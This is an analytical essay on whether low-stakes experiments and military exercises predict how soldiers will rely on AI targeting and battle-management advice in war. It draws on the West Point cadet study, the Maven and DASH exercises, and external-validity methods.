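# Do studies without real stakes predict how soldiers will rely on AI in war?

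## What reliance studies measure and what they leave out of war

A decision-support system is software that gives a person information or a recommendation and leaves the decision to them. Armed forces use such systems to sort intelligence, plan routes and supplies, and pick out targets. The American Maven Smart System combines data from many sensors and uses computer vision to identify targets. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites press reports that US Central Command used Maven heavily in the 2026 war against Iran, and that senior commanders got information in minutes that used to take hours or days. Commanders still make the decisions, but how much their decisions add depends on what they do with the system's output. Researchers have studied this behaviour mostly in people who are in no danger and whose mistakes hurt nobody.

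Reliance means acting on a system's advice. It is a behaviour, whereas trust is an attitude, and how much people rely on a system often doesn't match how much they trust it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, points out that a person may distrust a system and still have to use it. Another may report high trust mainly because the system tends to agree with them. A questionnaire about trust is therefore a poor guide to what soldiers will do.

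Automation bias is following wrong advice from a machine (an error of commission) or failing to act because the machine gave no prompt (an error of omission). *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) illustrates both with pilots. One shuts down a healthy engine because the system recommends it. Another lets the aircraft drift off its altitude because no alert sounds, although the altimeter shows the drift. Algorithm aversion, the opposite failing, is rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine.

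Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, define automation bias and algorithm aversion relative to a system's reliability: people with automation bias rely on the system more than its record warrants, and people with algorithm aversion overrule it despite evidence that they should not. These definitions are sensible but hard to apply to a single decision. Someone who follows a system that is right 95 times in 100, and has no other evidence to consult, will sometimes follow wrong advice without having been careless. Experiments avoid this problem by giving participants enough evidence to catch the error and then counting how often they follow the advice.

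### How an experiment scores reliance

Horowitz and Kahn ran their experiment online with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Each participant looked at ten pictures of aircraft and had ten or seven seconds to decide whether each was friendly or hostile, using the taper of the wings and the shape of the wingtips and tail. In most trials, the participant then saw advice from a source described as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either thoroughly tested or still in testing. The advice was right or wrong at random, and the participant could keep or change the first answer.

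Since there are only two possible answers, advice that contradicts the first answer can lead to four results.

| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Automation bias |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct rejection |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct use |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Algorithm aversion |

Researchers learn much less from trials in which the advice agrees with the participant's first answer. A participant who was wrong, received wrong advice and stayed wrong may have made the same mistake as the machine without relying on it. Ten of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review use an older scoring method that counts this as over-reliance. Another ten use a method from 2023 that leaves such trials out, so the same behaviour can produce different rates of over-reliance in two experiments.

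The bottom row of the table is the least reliable. Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They note that a person who sticks to a wrong answer may trust their own eyes without distrusting algorithms. The task also cannot measure errors of omission, because participants can revise an answer only after advice has appeared.

In 20 of the 22 experiments, participants give a first answer before they see the advice. This makes scoring possible, but it also means they have done part of the checking before the advice arrives. An operator who opens a list of machine-generated targets may not have formed any view beforehand. The standard design may therefore understate how often people in the field accept wrong advice, even if danger and death have no effect on reliance.

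### From the online vignette to the live exercise

The aircraft task is a vignette, a short written or pictured scenario that participants respond to. Vignettes are cheap, they reach thousands of people, and researchers can vary one detail at a time. They can include a time limit and an unclear picture, but little else that resembles war. Most of the participants are not soldiers either; 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used laypeople. Horowitz and Kahn defend their choice of the general public by arguing that fairly junior personnel identify aircraft, and that nothing suggests they would do it differently from anyone else. That may be true, but the same people might still behave differently in a war.

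A desktop simulation lasts longer than a vignette and gives participants more to do. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012), 56 engineering students supervised the simulated life-support system of a space capsule. When something broke, most of them received a diagnosis from an automated aid, which they could check by opening gauges and graphs while also handling side tasks. The software logged every gauge a participant opened, so researchers could see whether someone who followed bad advice had looked at the evidence first, which a vignette doesn't show.

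In a command-post exercise, a headquarters staff works through a simulated operation without troops in the field. The participants are professionals doing something close to their own jobs, in a team, with superiors watching, and a long exercise will tire them. Since 2025, the US Air Force has run a related series of experiments in which battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons from a control room, work with AI tools. One officer told the Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, that the conditions "resemble real-world battle management". Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* describes a later round that lasted two weeks and put an operational crew beside the software developers. DefenseScoop reported on a wargame in the series in May 2026. Some of the wrong advice came from the software itself, including the bad and even nonsensical options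 that TWZ's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* mentions.

Such exercises tend to lack an opponent. In 2016, The Strategy Bridge's *Train Like You Fight and the Command Post Exercise* compared the average command post exercise to a platoon attack on a plastic target that pops up on a timer. No opponent responds cunningly to what the staff does, so the exercise gives little feedback on how good the plan was.

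Live exercises use real troops and equipment in the field. The U.S. Army's *Training fact sheet* lists field training exercises, which are simulated operations in a live environment, and combined-arms exercises, in which units manoeuvre under live-fire conditions. Troops face weather, physical strain, some risk of accident and, in the better-equipped training areas, a human opposing force. But the two sides are not trying to kill each other, and no one dies if a staff approves the wrong target.

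### What no study can supply

Reliance studies leave out the stakes of a wartime decision, meaning the real harm that can follow from it. The most obvious is danger to oneself. An air-defence operator in a war may die for waiting too long, while a study participant faces no such risk. Other people may also die, whether civilians, comrades or the crew of a friendly aircraft. Personal accountability is a separate stake, because an officer who is safe and has killed nobody can still face an inquiry that ends a career.

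Exhaustion over days is a wartime condition separate from the stakes, as are haste and heavy workloads, because it would wear people down even if their answers had no consequences. Its effect on reliance is hard to predict. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) write in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that stress, workload and time pressure can worsen automation bias or reduce it.

The effect of a real enemy on reliance is harder to predict. In the aircraft experiment the advice was wrong at random, whereas an enemy tries to make it wrong with decoys and false signals, and will prefer errors that look plausible to whoever checks them.

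Research ethics keeps most of the conditions of war out of studies. Review boards generally expect researchers to obtain informed consent, to keep risks in proportion to what the work may teach, and to let participants stop when they like, which a gunner in combat may not do. No board would approve an experiment in which a wrong answer gets somebody killed. The same rules make accountability hard to study, because researchers usually promise that answers will stay confidential and will not harm participants' careers, which removes the blame whose effect they might want to study. Researchers can study some sleep loss, because volunteers can agree to it under supervision. They can also deceive participants into believing that they are in danger, but this raises ethical problems of its own.

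Even a researcher with access to a wartime headquarters would struggle to measure automation bias. Measuring it requires knowing which advice was wrong, and the most reliable way to know is to plant wrong advice at random, which nobody could do to a unit choosing real targets. Evidence from war therefore comes from unplanned errors that someone later discovered, usually because they ended badly.

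### Absolute and relative validity

Engineers who test cars in driving simulators have a similar difficulty. They can study dangerous situations safely, but their findings depend on people driving in the simulator as they do on the road. *The behavioral validity of dual-task driving performance* (Klüver, Herrigel and colleagues, 2016) compares five simulators with real driving and distinguishes two standards. A study has absolute validity if it produces the same level of behaviour as the real setting, and relative validity if it produces the same direction or ranking of effects, though the levels differ.

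An earlier comparison they cite found both absolute and relative validity. Drivers entered an address into a navigation device by three methods, in a simulator and on the road. They took the same time in both places, which is absolute validity. For vehicle control, the simulator achieved only relative validity, because the methods compared with one another as they did on the road but the measured levels differed.

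Researchers disagree about how strict the standard for relative validity should be. Suppose, with invented numbers, that soldiers follow wrong advice 20% of the time in a simulation and 50% of the time in war, and that a training course cuts these figures to 10% and 25%. The simulation greatly underestimated how often soldiers follow wrong advice in war, but it correctly showed that the course helps. Under the looser standard, which is used here, that is enough for relative validity. Klüver and colleagues would disagree, because they also require the size of the difference to match, and the course lowers the rate by 10 percentage points in the simulation but 25 in war.

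How accurate a study must be depends on the decision it informs. A designer choosing between two screen layouts needs only a study that ranks them correctly, even if soldiers in war would rely on the AI more or less than the participants did. The same study could mislead a commander who wants to know how many wrong recommendations will get past the staff, because that number depends on how much the staff actually rely on the AI.

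### A model of checking and detection

People follow wrong advice when they don't check it, or when they check it and miss the error. Let *c* be the checking rate, the share of recommendations that a person examines against other evidence before acting. Let *d* be the detection rate, the share of checks on wrong advice that find the error and lead the person to reject the advice. A person then rejects wrong advice with probability *cd* and follows it with probability 1 − *cd*. All the numbers below are invented.

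| Invented case | *c* | *d* | Wrong advice followed (1 − *cd*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.52 |
| More care | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.36 |
| Haste and fatigue | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.82 |
| More care, but tired | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.55 |

In the last case, people check 50% more often than at the starting point, but their checks are much worse, so the result barely changes. A researcher who measured only final answers would report that conditions made no difference, even though they changed both how often people checked and how well.

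The experiment by Manzey and colleagues shows why the two rates need separate measurement. Late in the session, the aid gave its 42 student users a false diagnosis, and 18 followed it. Seven of the 18 had skipped part of the check. The other 11 followed the diagnosis even though they had opened every gauge they needed and each one contradicted it. If all 24 students who rejected the diagnosis had checked it fully (an assumption), the rate of full checking (*c*) was 35/42, or 0.83, and the rate of rejecting the diagnosis after a full check (*d*) was 24/35, or 0.69. The students who caught the error slowed down when the readings did not fit the diagnosis. Those who missed it spent no longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right, which Manzey and colleagues describe as looking without seeing. In earlier experiments with the same kind of task, most of the people who followed wrong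 advice had not checked it properly, so the main reason people follow wrong advice differs between experiments.

Jovchevski and colleagues similarly distinguish weak automation bias, in which a person never consults the contrary evidence, from strong automation bias, in which the person is aware of it and defers to the machine anyway. Weak bias corresponds to a low *c*, and strong bias lowers *d*. But *d* also falls when a person looks at the evidence without noticing the conflict, which isn't deference. Jovchevski and colleagues would also exclude errors by operators who had no reasonable time to verify anything. That rule is fair for assigning blame, but predictions about war have to count those errors, since a lack of time may be the main thing that war adds.

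This crude model assumes that people follow all advice they do not check. It also treats *c* and *d* as independent, although a person who checks more items in the same hour will probably check each one less well. Finally, it leaves out the rejection of good advice, so a staff that rejected every recommendation would score perfectly while getting no benefit from the system.

The three views of how soldiers will rely on AI in war predict different things for *c* and *d*. If results from studies carry over, *c* and *d* in war will be close to their values in exercises, or will at least respond in the same direction to training and design. If real stakes lower reliance, the fear of killing the wrong people, or of being blamed for it, will raise *c*, and *d* will not fall. If war raises reliance, *c* will fall because recommendations arrive faster than anyone can examine them, and *d* will fall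 because tired people miss contrary evidence even when they look at it. Stakes could also raise *c* while lost sleep lowers *d* in the same headquarters, as in the last row of the table.

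## The view that results from exercises carry over to war

People who think that results from exercises carry over to war argue that reliance depends mostly on things an exercise can reproduce even if it doesn't feel like war, such as how well a person knows the task, how clear the evidence on the screen is, and what training has taught them to do with a recommendation. For example, an air-defence operator reads the same symbols in a simulation as in a battle. If the display leaves out the reading that would expose an error, the operator will miss the error in both.

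Researchers in a low-stakes study can also plant wrong advice at random. If people do worse with it than with correct advice, the wrong advice is almost certainly the cause.

Supporters of this view can also point to drill. Armies expect fear and exhaustion to impair judgement, which is one reason they make soldiers repeat a procedure until it takes little thought. A crew that has compared every machine-generated target with a second sensor through a hundred exercises may well do the same when the target is real. But drill probably does more to keep operators checking than to help them notice errors. A tired operator can open the right gauge out of habit, but some of the students in Manzey and colleagues' experiment opened every gauge they needed and still missed the contradiction.

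A more modest version of the view is only that exercises have relative validity, meaning that better-trained people should still do better than others in war, however much overall performance changes.

### The West Point experiment

The best evidence for this view comes from West Point, where Kahn and colleagues gave the aircraft identification task to 236 cadets in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians aged 25 or under who had attended university, drawn from the nine-country sample that Horowitz and Kahn had surveyed in 2022.

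The cadets came from a compulsory course in international relations. The course director emailed 529 of them, and 44.6% completed the survey, which took a median of 12 minutes. Those who finished earned a bonus of 0.1% of the points available in the course, regardless of how much of the bad advice they accepted.

Participants practiced on five untimed pictures with feedback, then saw ten timed ones, five easier and five harder. In the harder rounds, one of the three identifying features could be completely hidden, so nobody could verify the advice by eye. Kahn and colleagues therefore calculated automation bias from the easier rounds alone. The result describes people who could see the evidence and check it in seconds.

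In those rounds, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and civilians in 9.0%. The paper also gives predicted rates of 8.3% and 18.2%, from a statistical model that adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, background in AI, and attitudes to it. The two pairs of figures differ mainly because they count different things, and the adjustment explains little of the difference.

| | Cadets | Civilians |
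|---|---|---|
| Easier trials with AI advice, right or wrong | 516 | 1,592 |
| Trials in which the participant followed wrong advice | 20 | 143 |
| Share of all these trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Share of trials with wrong advice, assuming half the advice was wrong | 7.8% | 18.0% |
| Model's prediction for trials with wrong advice | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The lower figures include trials in which the AI was right and automation bias was impossible. The 8.3% figure is a better measure of how often these cadets gave in to bad advice. It is still an underestimate, because it includes trials in which the participant's first answer was already wrong and the bad advice agreed with it. When the AI contradicted a correct first answer, the rate must have been higher in both groups.

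The study establishes the direction of the gap much better than its size. In the model, a cadet's odds of following wrong advice were about 61% lower than a civilian's, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 19% to 81% lower.

The cause of the gap is also unclear. In the practice round, cadets identified 77% of the aircraft correctly and civilians only 52%, when guessing would have given about 50%. A person who is guessing has good reason to take advice, so part of the civilians' "bias" may have been a sensible response to being bad at the task. Cadets may have resisted bad advice partly because they could tell the aircraft apart. The model adjusts for practice scores, but five pictures are a rough measure of skill, so the adjustment probably did not remove all of the difference in skill between the groups.

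Nobody assigned people to West Point at random, either. The cadets were 72% male and the civilians 43%. The cadets answered in 2025, whereas the civilians, from nine countries, answered in 2022, and ChatGPT was released late that year. Kahn and colleagues reply that the task requires no knowledge of technology and that the average person still knows little about AI. That is a fair defence of comparing how well the two groups recognise aircraft, but a less convincing one of comparing how they treat advice from an AI. The researchers accept that they cannot prove that training caused the gap. Horowitz told Defense One (*West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds*, 2026) that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

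Still, a study outside West Point found a result in the same direction. In *Leading the Convoy*, 29 American special operations members and 126 undergraduates chose a route for a simulated convoy while a human adviser and an automated tool recommended different ones. The military group was more likely than the students to take a route that neither had recommended, which shows independence but not necessarily good judgement. The military participants also saw less risk in the scenario and found it less work than the students did. Experience may explain this, or the game may have seemed less real to people who knew what a convoy was like.

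### Did the cadets reject good advice?

Kahn and colleagues report almost identical rates of algorithm aversion, 44.4% of trials for cadets and 45.1% for civilians. They conclude that whatever protected the cadets from bad advice did not make them more willing to take good advice. The way they appear to have counted aversion makes this conclusion unreliable.

They define following the advice as switching to the answer it recommends, and they count not following correct advice as aversion. Taken literally, these definitions misclassify some people who showed no aversion. A cadet who correctly identifies a friendly aircraft, and keeps that answer when the AI gives the same one, would be scored as averse because the cadet hasn't switched.

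The total probably includes such cases. About half of the cadets' 516 trials, or 258, should have had correct advice, and the paper counts 229 cases of aversion, or 89% of those 258. Real aversion requires a wrong first answer, and cadets who got 77% right in practice are very unlikely to have first answered wrong in 89% of these easier trials.

The 516 trials that Kahn and colleagues report probably include many in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer, although they write that they kept only trials in which the AI contradicted it. With 236 cadets, five easier trials each, and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, there would be about 524 trials before any such filter. Most of the 229 were therefore probably cases in which the cadet was right and stayed right.

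This mistake doesn't affect the count of automation bias, because participants were counted only if they changed a right answer to a wrong one. But it undermines the paper's finding that both groups were far more prone to aversion than to bias. An officer who trusted the 44.4% figure might push soldiers to accept more advice, to correct a reluctance that the experiment didn't show.

Another result is more useful for predicting behaviour in the field. Cadets changed their answers 8.5% of the time when told that the adviser, human or AI, had been thoroughly tested, and 4.6% when told that it was still in testing. Civilians changed theirs about equally often in both cases, at 11.7% and 11.4%. (The paper's summary tables give overall switching rates about twice as high, at 14% and 23%, so the ratios deserve more confidence than the levels.) The cadets followed bad advice less than half as often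 as the civilians but scored slightly higher on trust in AI, 0.61 against 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1, so trust scores alone would have wrongly suggested that the cadets were more likely to follow it.

### What the Maven exercises measured

Military exercises ought to provide better evidence about war than a 12-minute survey, as long as somebody records what people do when the machine is wrong.

The best-known exercises of this kind are the 18th Airborne Corps' Scarlet Dragon series, in which soldiers and software companies jointly developed the Maven Smart System. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes how the units practised finding targets, filtering out unlawful ones, ranking the rest and assigning them to firing units. The exercises progressed from simple simulations to firing live rounds at practice targets. Probasco reports that roughly 20 people using Maven matched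 the performance of the American targeting cell of more than 2,000 staff in the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

This comparison has become the standard evidence for Maven's value. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, which also covers the system's use in the Iran war, calls it the most striking public measure of the productivity gain. Kahn and colleagues cite Probasco for a hundredfold cut in the time needed to target accurately, but her comparison shows a hundredfold cut in staff.

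Probasco's team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024 and watched one development exercise. Her report is mainly about how the army bought and built the system, and she considered the details of its use unfit to publish. She does not say whether "performance" in the comparison means targets per hour, minutes per target or accuracy, and she does not report how often the 20 people approved bad targets. A small cell could match a large one's speed by doing the same checks with better tools or by doing fewer checks.

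Probasco writes that the army's leaders want units to make 1,000 high-quality decisions in an hour, each one choosing or dismissing a target. If 20 people shared that work equally and one person handled each decision, they would have 72 seconds per decision. That may be plenty of time to assess a tank in the open but too little to assess a house.

Her interviews contain some evidence that users checked Maven's output, at least in exercises where developers sat beside them and wanted to hear complaints. Soldiers noticed that an algorithm's performance had fallen as the weather changed, and worked with the developers to improve it. Operators also switched algorithms off when they saw accuracy drop. But these accounts cover only errors that people noticed. Estimating a detection rate would also require knowing how many errors they missed.

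### What the Air Force measured

The US Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH, come closer to an experiment. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) describes the first sprint, held in April 2025. Battle managers worked through a combat scenario with their usual tools, and then through similar scenarios with new software. Average decision time fell to about a seventh of what it had been, and the software produced three times as many valid options. Since the run without the software always came first, some of the gain may have come from practice. The officer in charge said the machines made errors at about the same rate as the humans.

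The second sprint, in July 2025, was about choosing a weapon for each target. According to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. Nobody can examine 300 options in three minutes, so the battle managers depended on the software's ranking. In *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025), one of them told DefenseScoop that the tool ranked the available weapons. It often gave reasons for the ranking, which made battle managers more confident. A reliance researcher would want to know whether they were more confident only when the ranking was right.

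The software did make errors that could be studied. About 70% of one company's recommendations were valid, and the organisers judged that a single fix would have raised this above 90%. The Space Force representative on an Air Force team told TWZ that the software might, for example, propose a weapon with an infrared sensor when the target was under cloud. The question is whether a battle manager would notice the cloud and reject the weapon. If the software is right 70% of the time, a crew that accepts every recommendation will make a bad choice 30% of the time, while a crew that catches two in three errors will do so 10% of the time. The published results would be the same for both crews, because they describe the software's output and the speed of the work.

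The best tools had improved a lot by the third sprint, in September 2025. Henley (2026), in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, reports that 97% of their plans were viable, compared with 48% of the plans people made unaided, and that the tools took under a minute, compared with about 19 minutes for people. If those figures hold elsewhere, overruling the tools will usually be a mistake, and it will be good if people rely on them more. One lieutenant, sceptical at first, told Henley that her trust grew as she worked with outputs she described as about 80% solutions.

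High accuracy also makes reliance harder to study. At 97%, about one plan in 33 is bad, and the organisers of this sprint said they saw no hallucinations. The simulation only partly included weather, which had caused problems for the software in the summer, with staff announcing events such as airfield closures by hand. Crews may therefore have had little practice at catching errors while their trust was rising. Organisers can avoid this problem by planting errors in an exercise.

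The 2026 rounds have not filled the gap. After the May event, the Air Force told DefenseScoop that early trends showed faster decisions and that analysis was continuing (*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools in latest battle management*, 2026). Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration in latest DASH* describes software that displayed measures of the work process during each trial, so that companies and crews could immediately see what a tool had changed. The Air Force's human performance researchers have collected data on workload and teamwork since 2025. They may well have enough data to calculate how often crews accepted a bad recommendation, but the Air Force has not published that figure.

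Reliance on AI can be measured in a realistic setting. Hartzler and colleagues, who work on military training and simulation, recorded whether operators in a simulated mission complied with a system's recommendation, verified it or rejected it. If errors were also planted in the recommendations, researchers could measure how often trained operators check them and how often they catch the errors. The West Point survey measured the relevant behaviour, but in an artificial setting, and nothing was published on that behaviour from Scarlet Dragon or DASH, which were more realistic.

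### When the direction of an effect carries over

*Elements of External Validity* (Egami and Hartman, 2023) divides the problem of generalising a result into four parts, since the people, treatment, outcome and context may each differ. All four differ between West Point and a war. Cadets at West Point labelled pictures in a voluntary survey, whereas officers in a war would be approving strikes during combat.

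The advice in the survey was wrong about half the time, and no army would knowingly field a system that bad. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found more automation bias when a system was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied. A good system in the field could therefore produce more automation bias than the survey did, even without the effects of danger or exhaustion.

According to *Generalization Issues in Conjoint Experiment* (2024), most research on external validity deals with differences between populations. Discussion of the West Point study has likewise focused largely on whether cadets resemble other soldiers. A larger survey of serving officers would settle that question, but it would not address the difference in context between a study and war.

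Predicting the size of an effect in a new context is hard, so researchers sometimes predict only whether it is positive or negative (its sign). *AExGym* (2024), a set of test problems for designing experiments, describes sign generalisation as predicting the sign of an average effect at sites where nobody has measured it. For West Point, the question is whether, in a war, trained people would still follow wrong advice less often than untrained people.

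Suppose training caused the whole West Point gap. Let *b* be the effect of training in the survey, about −10 percentage points, and let *k* be the interaction between training and war, meaning how much war changes that effect. The effect of training in war is then *b* + *k*, so training still helps as long as *k* is below about 10 points. War may also make everyone follow wrong advice more often, but an equal rise in both groups doesn't change the difference between them. The first row of this table uses the rounded West Point predictions, and the other rows are invented.

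| Case | Untrained | Trained | Effect of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 18% | 8% | −10 points |
| War adds 30 points to both | 48% | 38% | −10 points |
| War adds 30 points to the untrained, 36 to the trained | 48% | 44% | −4 points |
| War adds 30 points to the untrained, 45 to the trained | 48% | 53% | +5 points |

The survey would be badly wrong about levels in all three wars but right about the sign of the effect in two. In the last row, the interaction is larger than the original effect and reverses its sign.

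There is a general reason to expect *k* to be small. Boyarsky, Egami and Namkoong (2026), in *A Sensitivity Framework for Assessing External Validity*, describe the effect hierarchy principle, a rule of thumb from experimental design that simple effects are more likely to matter than the effects of combinations. For example, training that helps in one place usually helps at least a little in another. But combat is an extreme setting, so the rule may not hold there.

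The West Point results also suggest how the interaction might arise. If cadets did better because they compared wings and tails carefully, and stress or haste stops people from doing so, then in war the cadets would lose their advantage. The two groups would then do about equally badly, so the effect would shrink towards zero without changing sign.

Training would do harm only if it taught soldiers something that fails in war, and relying on test records may be an example. The cadets gave more weight to an adviser described as thoroughly tested, which is sensible in peacetime. But an army will describe nearly every system it fields as tested, and an enemy who has learned to deceive the system can make that description out of date overnight. Soldiers who had learned to rely on test records might then follow the system further than people who ignored such records. No experiment has shown this,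 and in the survey cadets switched less often than civilians even when the adviser was well tested.

### Why more cadets would not settle it

Boyarsky and colleagues show why a bigger version of the same study cannot measure *k*. More participants at one site make the estimate for that site more precise, but they add no information about how the effect changes between sites. One of their examples uses six trials of small loans to predict the result in Bosnia, where nine features of the lending environment might matter. Six trials allow at most five comparisons between sites, so at least four combinations of the features stayed undetermined, however many people had taken part. West Point is one site, so it allows no such comparisons.

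A second setting helps to a limited extent, as another invented case built on the paper's two-site example shows. Training lowers the rate of following wrong advice by 10 points in a survey without danger or lost sleep, and by 7 points in a hard field exercise that adds one unit of each. Danger and lost sleep together reduce the benefit by 3 points, but the data cannot show how much each contributes. If their effects are linear and additive, a researcher can predict that the benefit will be 4 points when both double.

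The researcher cannot predict the benefit of training for a well-rested crew in danger, such as the crew of an air-defence battery on the first night of a war. Danger alone might reduce the benefit by 12 points while lost sleep raises it by 9. This sounds far-fetched, but the researcher can rule it out only by making an assumption about people that does not come from the data. If no single condition can change the benefit by more than 8 points, training lowers the crew's rate by between 2 and 15 points, and the direction of the effect holds. If the limit is 12 points, training might do anything from lowering the rate by 19 points to raising it by 2. Anyone who claims that the direction of an effect will carry over to war is assuming such a limit, usually without giving a number.

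The direct way to measure an interaction is to randomise both of its parts. EGAP's *10 Things You Need to Know About External Validity* recommends a factorial design, in which the researcher assigns the suspected moderator independently of the treatment. Researchers could train half of a group of soldiers on automation bias, then have half of the trained and half of the untrained soldiers do the task after a night without sleep. Randomising both would also deal with the problem that nobody was assigned to West Point at random. EGAP concedes that cost and statistical power may rule such designs out. Detecting an interaction as large as the main effect takes about four times as many people as detecting the main effect, and a smaller interaction takes more still. Researchers could impose only mild versions of wartime conditions, so they would still have to extrapolate to war, though less far.

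Several studies that seem to agree are weak evidence that their results carry over to war. Tara Slough and Scott Tyson show that replication does not, in general, teach researchers about external validity, and can mislead them unless the studies have compatible designs. The rate of bias at West Point measures how often people followed wrong advice, while the DASH results mostly measure speed and software quality. The low rate in the first and the good results in the second therefore shouldn't be counted as two signs that soldiers handle AI advice well.

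### The objection that nobody will die

For more than sixty years, wargamers have argued about what games can predict. In 1964, Robert Levine, Thomas Schelling and William Jones exchanged papers on crisis games, in which officials and experts play governments in an imaginary confrontation. The RAND Corporation, a research institute, reissued the exchange in 1991 as *Crisis Games 27 Years Later*. Levine doubted that a game could be evidence about a real crisis. Schelling, an economist who had run several games, valued them largely because they produced moves and misunderstandings that an analyst working alone would not have imagined.

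Players know that nobody will die. They can order a strike out of curiosity, or because the afternoon is nearly over, without being troubled by it afterwards. If that changes how they play, the results are evidence only of how people behave in games. The same applies to a battle manager in Las Vegas who accepts a bad weapon match and loses only a simulated aircraft.

Reid Pauly's *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (2018), a study of American wargames from the Cold War, found that players were very reluctant to use nuclear weapons, although using them would have killed nobody. This suggests that players don't simply become reckless in games. The finding offers some reassurance, but it is ambiguous, because players may have felt something like the real inhibition or may have been acting the part of a responsible leader in front of colleagues. In *Wargaming for International Relations Research*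 (2022), Erik Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Jacquelyn Schneider defend games as a way to study how experts decide when they must deal with one another and with the results of their own moves. That is a strong argument for using games rather than questionnaires, but it does not show that the results of a move in a game weigh on players as real deaths would.

Supporters of the carry-over view argue more convincingly that reliance studies measure something much simpler than crisis games do. A crisis game follows one path through a political confrontation, and a different group of players might have taken another. A reliance experiment scores hundreds of small judgements with known right answers. Noticing that a wingtip has the wrong shape depends on eyesight, practice and time, and knowing that the aircraft is imaginary should have little effect on these.

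The reply is more convincing for the detection rate than for the checking rate. Checking takes effort, and people may not bother when nothing depends on it. The cadets had almost no material reason to try hard, yet when they received wrong advice, they followed it only about one time in twelve. If the prospect of killing a friendly crew made them look more carefully, they would follow wrong advice even less often, and the survey would have overstated their reliance in war.

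## The view that real stakes make people rely on AI less

People who expect soldiers to rely on AI less in war argue that people grow warier of machines as the consequences of a mistake get worse, and that killing the wrong person is about the worst mistake possible. An officer who approves a recommendation without questioning it in an exercise should therefore hesitate when the strike is real. If so, studies without real stakes overstate how much soldiers will rely on AI in war, and the automation bias that researchers find in them is close to the most we should expect there.

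The claim about wariness comes from research on algorithm aversion, which Horowitz and Kahn summarise as showing that people become more cautious about trusting algorithms as the stakes of a decision rise. Shereshevsky (2026), who teaches law at the University of Haifa, applies the claim to war in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*. Shereshevsky writes that legal and ethical scholars often assume without evidence that officers will rubber-stamp whatever an AI system recommends, and that they have repeated this so often that it may become conventional wisdom.

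Horowitz and Kahn's aircraft experiment varied the difficulty of the task but not the consequences of a mistake, so they did not test the claim themselves. People who got advice from an AI changed their answers about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds than in the easier ones. The harder rounds always came last, so practice or boredom may explain some of this difference. In war, high-stakes decisions are often hard too, such as whether a blurred shape on a screen is a friendly aircraft. High stakes might make an officer warier of the AI while the difficulty of the decision makes the officer more likely to rely on it.

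### Which mistake costs more

An officer who receives a recommendation to strike can err by approving a strike on the wrong target or by rejecting a strike on a real one, which may then escape or fire first. Let *W* be the harm done by a wrong strike, *M* the harm done by missing a real target, and *p* the probability that the recommendation is right. An officer who cannot check the recommendation and wants to do as little harm as possible should approve the strike if *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*W*, or equivalently, if *p* is greater than *W*/(*W* + *M*). The numbers below are invented.

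| Invented case | *W* | *M* | Approve if the system is right more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 1 | 1 | 50% of the time |
| War, with both harms far greater | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% of the time |
| Strike on a crowded building | 9,000 | 1,000 | 90% of the time |
| Missile heading for the crew | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10% of the time |

If a wrong strike and a missed target were both a thousand times more harmful in war than in a survey, the threshold for acting on the machine's advice would stay the same. An officer has reason to rely on the machine less only when a wrong strike becomes more harmful relative to a missed target. That is the case for a strike near civilians, but not for an air-defence crew, who may die if they reject a correct warning. The argument that stakes lower reliance therefore applies much better to attacks planned from a safe headquarters than to self-defence.

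More generally, higher stakes should make people check recommendations more often. A check finds an error with probability *d*, so checking a recommendation to strike prevents, on average, harm of (1 − *p*)*dW*. The check is worth making if this harm outweighs the time and effort it takes. With a system that is right nine times in ten and a detection rate of 0.8, the harm prevented is 0.08*W*. In a survey *W* is close to zero, so a participant who wants to finish can reasonably skip the check, but in a war *W* may be dozens of lives. On this reasoning, real stakes raise the checking rate when officers have time to spare, but don't change the detection rate.

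### *Black Box Warfare*

The largest experimental military study of the question is *Black Box Warfare*, by Shandler, Gross and Shereshevsky, published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July 2026. The researchers replicated the interface and functions of a real AI decision-support system for military targeting. In two experiments, they tested the replica with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, more than eight times the number of cadets in the West Point study. According to press reports, the Israeli military has used such systems in Gaza and against Iran.

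*The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, a University of Haifa project, is an experimental survey, according to its own page. Participants in simulated scenarios assess intelligence that either an AI system or human analysts have provided about a target. The researchers wanted to know whether people would defer to the AI because it seems objective, or prefer the analysts because nobody is clearly accountable for an AI's errors.

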